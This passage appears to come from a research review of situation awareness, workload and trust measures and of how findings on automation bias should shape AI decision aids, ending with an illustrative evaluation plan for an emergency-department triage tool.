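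The 2026 meta-analysis *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* found a moderate association between situation awareness and performance. It also examined seven factors that might influence situation awareness, of which the type of task had the strongest association. Comparing one person's score in a cockpit with another's in an operating theatre would therefore be unwise.

### Gaze scores in the dial task

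De Winter and colleagues proposed measuring situation awareness from eye movements, using data from Eisma and colleagues' dial experiment with 86 students. The gaze score was the share of crossings during which a student looked at the relevant dial. Every 90 seconds, the screen went blank and the students reported the state of the dials.

Across people, the gaze score correlated at 0.78 with the share of crossings they detected. For single crossings, the correlation was 0.31, because looking at a dial didn't guarantee a response and people sometimes responded without looking. Answers to the questions about the blank screen were only weakly related to performance.

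The gaze score has a built-in advantage, though, because it measures a step in the task. People usually have to look at a dial to detect a crossing. De Winter and colleagues similarly criticise a study in which SAGAT predicted how well people anticipated road hazards (r = 0.56), arguing that anticipating hazards is nearly the same thing as situation awareness.

It is also unclear why we should call the gaze score situation awareness. The score measures whether people looked at the right place at the right time, which earlier sections called attention allocation, but not whether they understood what they saw or could predict what would happen next. Calling it situation awareness makes the result sound broader without adding evidence.

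### Do workload measures agree?

If workload is a single property, ratings, physiological signals and secondary tasks should mostly rise and fall together. Matthews and colleagues describe a study in which people's ratings were largely unrelated to measures from five physiological sensors, and those measures were largely unrelated to each other. Other studies have found agreement, and the evidence may be stronger when researchers follow the same person over time. But agreement isn't consistent enough across tasks to support the idea that workload is a single property.

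The table gives four of the ten results that Matthews and colleagues list on how well NASA-TLX ratings predict performance. A high "own performance" rating means people thought they did badly, so a negative correlation in the last column means they judged their performance fairly accurately.

| Task | People | Total workload and performance | "Own performance" rating and performance |
|---|---|---|---|
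| Watching for rare signals, 12 minutes | 342 | −0.01 | −0.42 |
| Watching for rare signals, 36 minutes, with a cognitive task | 101 | −0.31 | −0.45 |
| Operating a ground robot: noticing changes | 150 | −0.23 | −0.23 |
| Operating a ground robot: identifying threats | 150 | −0.02 | −0.12 |

In the largest study, total workload was unrelated to performance, but people had a fair idea of how well they had done. The total includes the "own performance" rating, so some of the correlations in the third column may reflect people's awareness of their mistakes rather than how demanding they found the task.

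Endsley and Sasangohar reply that different measures capture different aspects of how people perceive and respond to workload. They may well be right, in which case "workload increased" is an incomplete finding unless researchers also say whether people felt busier, had less capacity for a second task or showed a physiological change. Matthews and colleagues suggest treating ratings as measures of self-perception, which may be only loosely related to brain activity.

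### Do trust ratings predict reliance?

Trust ratings seem to be a poor guide to who will rely on an aid. In *The relationship of trust and dependence* (2024), Colleen Patton and Christopher Wickens reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence, and found that the correlation between them across people was quite low on average. As automation became more reliable, people's trust ratings rose about twice as fast as their dependence on it.

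Trust can be a meaningful construct even if it correlates weakly with reliance, because reliance has other causes. Controllers may follow an aid they distrust because they have no time to check it, or check one they trust because a mistake would be disastrous. Trust may matter more when people have time to choose. In the experiment on aircraft conflicts, for example, the advice of a highly reliable aid had more influence on people who trusted it more.

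Some of the weakness probably comes from the questionnaires. In a widely used one, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, people rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Some statements are about whether the system is deceptive, dependable or reliable, and one is "I am familiar with the system." Someone who has used an aid long enough to learn its faults could rate that item higher because of the same experience that made her distrust the aid.

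People who rate their trust after using an aid may infer it from what they have just done ("I followed it every time, so I must trust it"). A correlation between trust and reliance would then be poor evidence that trust caused the reliance. A better test would be to measure trust first and see whether it predicts how people respond the next time the aid gives wrong advice.

### Too many constructs

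Researchers often explain one construct by another, which makes the labelling problem worse. In *Psychological constructs in driving automation*, Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues (2016) searched for claims about how 15 constructs affect one another, including workload, attention, vigilance, fatigue, stress and complacency. In 43 articles, the most common claim was that mental workload increases attention, with 13 mentions. The articles differed on whether some other effects, such as that of feedback on attention, were positive or negative.

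Heikoop and colleagues counted a claim whether an article had tested it, inferred it or repeated it from earlier work. Thirteen mentions could therefore come from a few widely cited experiments. The team used the counts to build a testable model, leaving out six constructs with too few mentions, including complacency and vigilance. The model summarises what researchers in the field tend to say about drivers, but does not establish whether those claims are true.

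Some links may also be true by definition. If a researcher defines workload as the demand that tasks place on a person, the claim that greater task demands increase workload can't be false. The claim becomes testable if she measures the two separately, for example by setting the traffic density in a simulator and timing responses to a second task.

### Which uses hold up

The constructs are most useful for comparing designs. If the same pilots use two displays in random order and answer the same questions with each, differences between pilots largely cancel out, and it matters less whether the score reflects a single state of mind. In Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis, SAGAT detected the differences researchers were looking for in 94% of cases, compared with 64% for SPAM.

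A better score doesn't always mean a better design, though. De Winter and colleagues describe a 2009 study of a planning task in which teams communicated by voice alone, by video or by data link. SAGAT scores got worse as the technology got richer, apparently because people had less to remember when the system held the information. A designer who relied on SAGAT alone would have chosen voice only. Bakdash and colleagues warn that improving situation awareness may not improve performance much, so comparisons of designs should measure performance too.

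The constructs can also help predict performance, but the correlations are modest and vary a lot between tasks. A score is worth collecting if it improves on predictors that are easier to collect, such as cognitive tests or a record of what people checked. Few of the studies described here tested whether scores do this.

These constructs are hardest to defend when they are used to explain what caused an accident. To show that complacency contributed to a crash, investigators would need evidence from before the crash that the crew checked less than a stated standard required, and reason to think that more checking would have revealed the problem. They would also need to know how crews behave on flights that end safely. If most crews at Lexington chatted during the taxi and still found the right runway, the conversation explains little, and investigators should look harder at the airport's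 signs, lights and charts.

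## How should the findings shape AI-assisted decision systems?

The designer of a decision aid can choose which part of the work the software does, what it displays with its advice, when the advice appears and what users must do before they accept it, but not how attentive those users will be. Researchers have tested all four of these design choices. Many of the changes that help people catch wrong advice also have drawbacks when the advice is right.

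### Information or a recommendation

Sarter and Schroeder tested two kinds of aid for pilots dealing with icing. A status display only identified the icing, while a command display recommended an action. Pilots did better with either display than with no aid, as long as its information was accurate. Wrong information did the most harm when it came from the command display and when the icing conditions were unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder therefore suggested status displays for high-risk work, unless the aid is perfectly reliable. But a follow-up experiment did not replicate the difference between the displays.

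Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman found a similar effect in 2007, when 18 people made targeting decisions in a military simulation. The participants' accuracy fell from 89% to 70% when the advice was wrong. When the aids were fairly reliable, wrong output reduced accuracy more if the aid recommended a decision than if it only organised the information. When the aids were less reliable, wrong output from either kind reduced accuracy.

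A 19-point fall matters only when the advice is wrong, so the choice between a recommendation and an information display also depends on how often that happens and how much harm the mistakes do. Suppose an information display would give 86% accuracy when it is right and 80% when it is wrong. If all mistakes are equally bad, the recommendation is the better design unless it is wrong more than 23% of the time. If mistakes under wrong advice do ten times as much harm, that limit falls to 3%. A difference that large could easily arise if the aid tends to fail on rare and serious cases.

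In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call the general pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies ranked the designs in each study from less to more automation. More automation went with better routine performance (an average rank correlation of 0.51) and worse performance after the automation broke down (−0.34). It also went, less strongly, with lower workload and lower situation awareness.

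The trade-off looked steepest where designs went from analysing information to selecting an action, with correlations of 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rank correlation ignores the size of a difference, so an experiment with only two designs scores −1 for any significant decline. The figure also appears to come from two experiments, both by the same research group.

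Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex systems, which they think differ in kind from simple ones. They tested the effect in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), where licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. Situation awareness rose with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and failure handling did not appear.

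Wickens and colleagues replied that a valve in the plant had failed, while the software that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. More help from working software might well make a broken valve easier to handle. The experiment measured situation awareness by asking which readings were important, rather than what they were at the time. With only eight crews in each condition, it could also have missed a real difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

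These are good objections to using the nuclear study as a test of wrong advice, but they don't show that the trade-off affects experts in complex work. Until someone tests such experts with wrong advice, a reasonable default is to automate the gathering and organising of evidence first. Designers can add recommendations if trials show that users still catch enough of the wrong ones.

### Confidence values

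An aid's average reliability does little to help users decide whether to follow it in a particular case. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each with an aid that detected icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated value of the system's confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing, more often reversed their first response when it wasn't working, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

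Later research on AI advice is less encouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments and found that showing the AI's confidence did not significantly affect how well people performed with it. Raees and Papangelis also list showing uncertainty among the interventions that had no effect on appropriate reliance. Confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, as reported in *First Impressions* (2026), but better calibrated trust doesn't guarantee better decisions.

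Suppose a nurse is right about 70% of patients and an AI tool is right about 80%. If she can't tell which patients either of them will get wrong, she should follow the tool every time. Now suppose the tool displays its confidence, and is right 90% of the time in the two thirds of cases where confidence is high and 60% of the time in the rest. If she follows only the high-confidence advice, uses her own judgement otherwise, and is equally good at both kinds of case, she will be right in ⅔ × 90% + ⅓ × 70% = 83% of cases, compared with 80% if she always follows the tool.

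If the low-confidence advice were right 75% of the time, she should follow that too, and the display would not improve her decisions. A confidence value can help her choose between the tool's answer and her own only if it identifies cases in which she would do better alone. The pilots also had the advantage of feeling how the aircraft responded, so they could correct a wrong decision, whereas a radiologist may not learn of a mistake for months.

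The value also has to be accurate, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that reliable uncertainty estimates are still difficult to compute for language models. A designer should therefore check, on past cases, that advice labelled "90% confident" is right about nine times in ten, and compare the accuracy of low-confidence advice with that of users working alone. If users are less accurate than the tool even on its least confident cases, the display gives them no reason to overrule the tool.

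### Explanations and evidence

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides most attempts to reduce over-reliance into two groups. Some encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves, and others help them understand the AI and how reliable it is. Explanations could do either, but they can also backfire.

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), professional tutors and online crowd workers made decisions about tutoring with the help of AI suggestions. Written reasoning from the AI significantly increased over-reliance (p = 0.004), but highlighting passages in the text had no significant effect (p = 0.48). One possible reason is that highlighting only directs people's attention, while written reasoning also supplies a judgement. When participants saw only the AI's label, the average over-reliance rate was 66% for tutors and 76% for crowd workers, so expertise gave only partial protection.

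Meta-analyses are inconsistent on whether explanations help people who use AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024. In their update, which covers only generative AI, they found that AI improved people's performance more when it came with an explanation (p = 0.002; Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). However, this result compares different experiments, and the team tested many other factors without correcting for the number of tests. People may also have performed better simply because they followed a good AI more often.

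The type of explanation may matter. Raees and Papangelis report no effect for explanations that show similar examples or the features that most influenced the AI, but a benefit for deductive explanations, which apply a general rule to the case. Their table sorts interventions only by the direction of their effect, so it doesn't show how large the benefit was.

Designers who want users to weigh the evidence should put the relevant lines of the report or the abnormal reading next to the advice, rather than only linking to them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites an experiment in which people opened one or more of the sources only 22% to 28% of the time. The links may still have influenced people who didn't open them, because merely citing a reputable source makes an answer look credible.

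A decision system could also leave out the single recommendation. In "evaluative AI", which Tim Miller proposed in 2023, the system lists evidence for and against each possible answer. A doctor would see the evidence for and against a fracture and have to reach her own conclusion. This should make it harder to follow a wrong diagnosis without thinking, but it gives her more to read, and a busy doctor may just count the points on each side. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a compromise in which the system explains alternative answers when its confidence is low and only the top answer when its confidence is high.

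### Making people think before they accept

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three cognitive forcing functions, which discourage people from accepting advice quickly, on 199 people. Participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion in one version, click to see it in another, and wait for it in the third. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations.

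People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a designer who relied on satisfaction surveys would probably remove the feature that helped users catch the most mistakes. Forcing functions were also more effective for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so they may do least for the users who most need them.

Across the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, seven interventions or conditions improved appropriate reliance, five made it worse and six had no clear effect. Cognitive forcing was among those that improved it, while self-assessment, in which people judge their own ability, was among those that made it worse. Most of the participants were novices, so the results are a weak guide to how an experienced nurse would respond to the same prompt hundreds of times a week.

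Structured reflection may work better than a delay alone, because it gives people something to do with the time. *First Impressions* describes an experiment by Li and colleagues on predicting diabetes, in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. A prompt to "think carefully" is easier to ignore, like the instruction to verify in Skitka's experiment with 144 students.

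A prompt that adds 20 seconds for each of 200 patients a day takes more than an hour of nursing time. Raees and Papangelis also report that people over-rely on AI less when a correct answer is worth much more to them than the effort of finding it. Both points favour keeping prompts for advice that would do serious harm if wrong. If a prompt appears on every case, users will probably learn to click through it, as developers do with permission requests.

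Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice seems to make them follow it less often without making them better at choosing when to follow it. This is therefore probably most useful when people follow wrong advice too often and would usually have been right alone.

A second opinion can come from a colleague or another AI system. In a 2024 experiment by Zhuoran Lu and colleagues, showing people a second opinion with every AI recommendation reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. When people could choose whether to request a colleague's opinion, over-reliance sometimes fell without a rise in under-reliance. Giving opinions only on request also takes less of the colleague's time, but people who don't doubt a wrong recommendation won't ask for help.

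Accountability affects users' motivation. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick held some participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer omission and commission errors than people who weren't accountable. The result supports the earlier finding that pilots who felt accountable checked more, and it is better evidence of cause because the experimenters controlled who was accountable.

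What people are accountable for affects how they use an AI's advice. A hospital that disciplines nurses for overruling the AI, or for missing a waiting-time target, gives them a reason to accept the AI's advice quickly. Holding users accountable for accuracy is fair only if they have the time and information to check the advice, and it can make them defensive. A nurse who expects blame for every missed emergency may mark too many patients as urgent.

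### Is the combination better than either alone?

Most developers compare people who use their tool with people who don't, and by that standard AI usually helps. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues measured the difference with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but they did worse, by 0.23, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

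The 2026 update, based on 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis, shows the same pattern. People with generative AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 70th. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced this shortfall to 0.20.

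Comparing a human-AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone may exaggerate the combination's shortfall. Researchers pick the winner after seeing the results, so if the person and the AI are about equally good, the winner's score is partly luck. The combination gets only one score, so it has no such advantage. This bias should be small when one of the two is clearly better, and the 2024 analysis found large differences in those cases. The combination scored 0.54 below the AI when the AI was better, and 0.46 above people when people were better.

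One set of experiments shows both patterns with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time in each task.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, for example, have little basis for overruling the AI. If that is right, giving a person the final say on every case, as is usual, works worst on the tasks where AI most outperforms people. This problem will become more common as AI improves.

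A designer could instead divide the work, giving the AI the parts it does better and people the rest. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments with a division fixed in advance, and their average gain over the better of the person or the AI working alone (0.22) could have been due to chance. In the 2026 data, some division of labour was associated with better results (p = 0.031). That comparison has the same weaknesses as the one for explanations, so it is a good reason to run experiments, but not yet to reorganise work in practice.

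There are reasons besides accuracy to keep a person involved in a decision. A patient may want someone to be accountable for the decision, and a reviewer may notice a problem that the test cases didn't include. But a developer who claims that human review makes a system safer should compare the reviewed system with the AI alone.

### What EU law requires

Designers of many systems won't be free to leave people out. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The system must enable its overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. It must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article mentions particularly for systems that give recommendations.

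These duties do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the eight categories of high-risk use in the Act's Annex III. The oversight requirements did not change. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028, which is consistent with the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), where the Act takes full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments are more cosmetic than real and have mainly bought time. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so the December 2027 date applies to them, although the August 2028 date may be relevant if the tool is also a medical device.

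Making users aware of automation bias is a weak goal. The AutoCAMS participants knew that the aid could fail, and many still followed its wrong diagnosis. A provider could explain automation bias in the manual and in training without changing how often users accept wrong advice. Experiencing the aid's failures seems to change users' behaviour more than warnings do. The article sets no maximum rate of over-reliance, so providers who want to show that oversight works will have to choose a measure themselves.

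### An evaluation plan for a triage tool

Suppose a hospital plans to use an AI tool in its emergency department. The tool reads a patient's symptoms, vital signs and history, and recommends "urgent" or "can wait". A nurse makes the final decision. The plan below uses records of past patients, so no one is at risk. All its figures are invented.

The most dangerous mistake is when the tool recommends "can wait" for a patient who needs urgent care and the nurse agrees. For example, an older patient with a serious infection might have no fever and complain only of feeling tired. Her fast breathing would be in the record, but the nurse might not look at it, or might see it and assume the tool had taken it into account.

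The main measure is the share of these patients that nurses still mark as urgent. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* calls rejecting wrong advice corrective override and following correct advice correct adherence. The hospital needs to measure both, because a nurse who marked every patient as urgent would score perfectly on corrective override. It should also record overall accuracy, the time per patient and which readings the nurse opened. The hospital can use trust and workload questionnaires to help explain the results, but not to determine them.

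Before seeing any nurse's answers, a panel of senior doctors decides which patients were urgent, using what happened to them later. The panel also judges whether the signs were already in the record at triage, so that nurses aren't marked down for failing to predict something they couldn't have known.

**The comparison groups.** A hundred nurses each assess 50 patients in each of three sessions, which they do in random order:

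- without the tool
- with the tool's recommendation on screen from the start
- with abnormal readings highlighted first, and the recommendation only after the nurse has answered

Each nurse sees different patients in each session, and the patients rotate between conditions so that each condition gets the same mix. The tool's own recommendations provide a fourth comparison without extra work.

In every set of 50, the tool wrongly recommends "can wait" for three patients. If errors were much more common, nurses would learn to distrust it. The first error comes late in each session, and the hospital analyses it separately because people often become more careful after catching an aid's mistake. With three such patients each, a hundred nurses give 300 answers per condition. If nurses caught 60% of the errors with one design and 72% with the other, the 95% confidence interval for the difference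 would run from about 4 to 20 points. Allowing for each nurse answering three times would widen it somewhat.

**The result that would change the design.** The hospital writes down its response to each result before it collects any data.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Nurses catch at least as many of these patients with the recommendation as without it, and are more accurate overall | Keep the simple design |
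| They catch at least 5 points fewer, and mostly hadn't opened the abnormal reading | Highlight the readings and delay the recommendation, if the third condition shows that this helps |
| They catch at least 5 points fewer, although they opened the reading and can report it afterwards | Replace the recommendation with evidence for and against, and test again |
| The tool alone is more accurate than nurses using it | Test a division of labour, and find out which of its correct recommendations nurses reject |
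| The delayed recommendation makes nurses mark many more safe patients as urgent | Limit the delay to high-risk cases |

The second and third rows require more than a log of clicks, so the session should stop after a few of the patients for the nurse to answer questions about what the readings were. Some of these stops should follow patients the tool got right, because stopping only after errors would reveal the errors to the nurse.

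Even a design that works may take too much time. Suppose the department sees 200 patients a day and the tool wrongly recommends "can wait" for four of them. Raising the share of these errors caught from 60% to 72% would catch about one more every two days. If delaying the recommendation adds 20 seconds per patient, it adds 67 minutes of work a day, or about 140 minutes for each extra error caught. Suppose instead that the delay applied only to the 50 patients with both an abnormal reading and a "can wait" recommendation, and that three of the four errors were among them. With the same rise in the share caught, each extra error caught would take about 46 minutes.

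The hospital should keep measuring once the tool is in use, because nurses who work with it for years may become less able to triage without it. For one patient in 50, chosen at random, it could ask for the nurse's own answer before showing the recommendation. That is four patients a day. If a tenth of patients are urgent, this gives about 146 urgent cases a year, enough to estimate a catch rate of 80% to within about 6 or 7 points. A small decline would take several years to detect.
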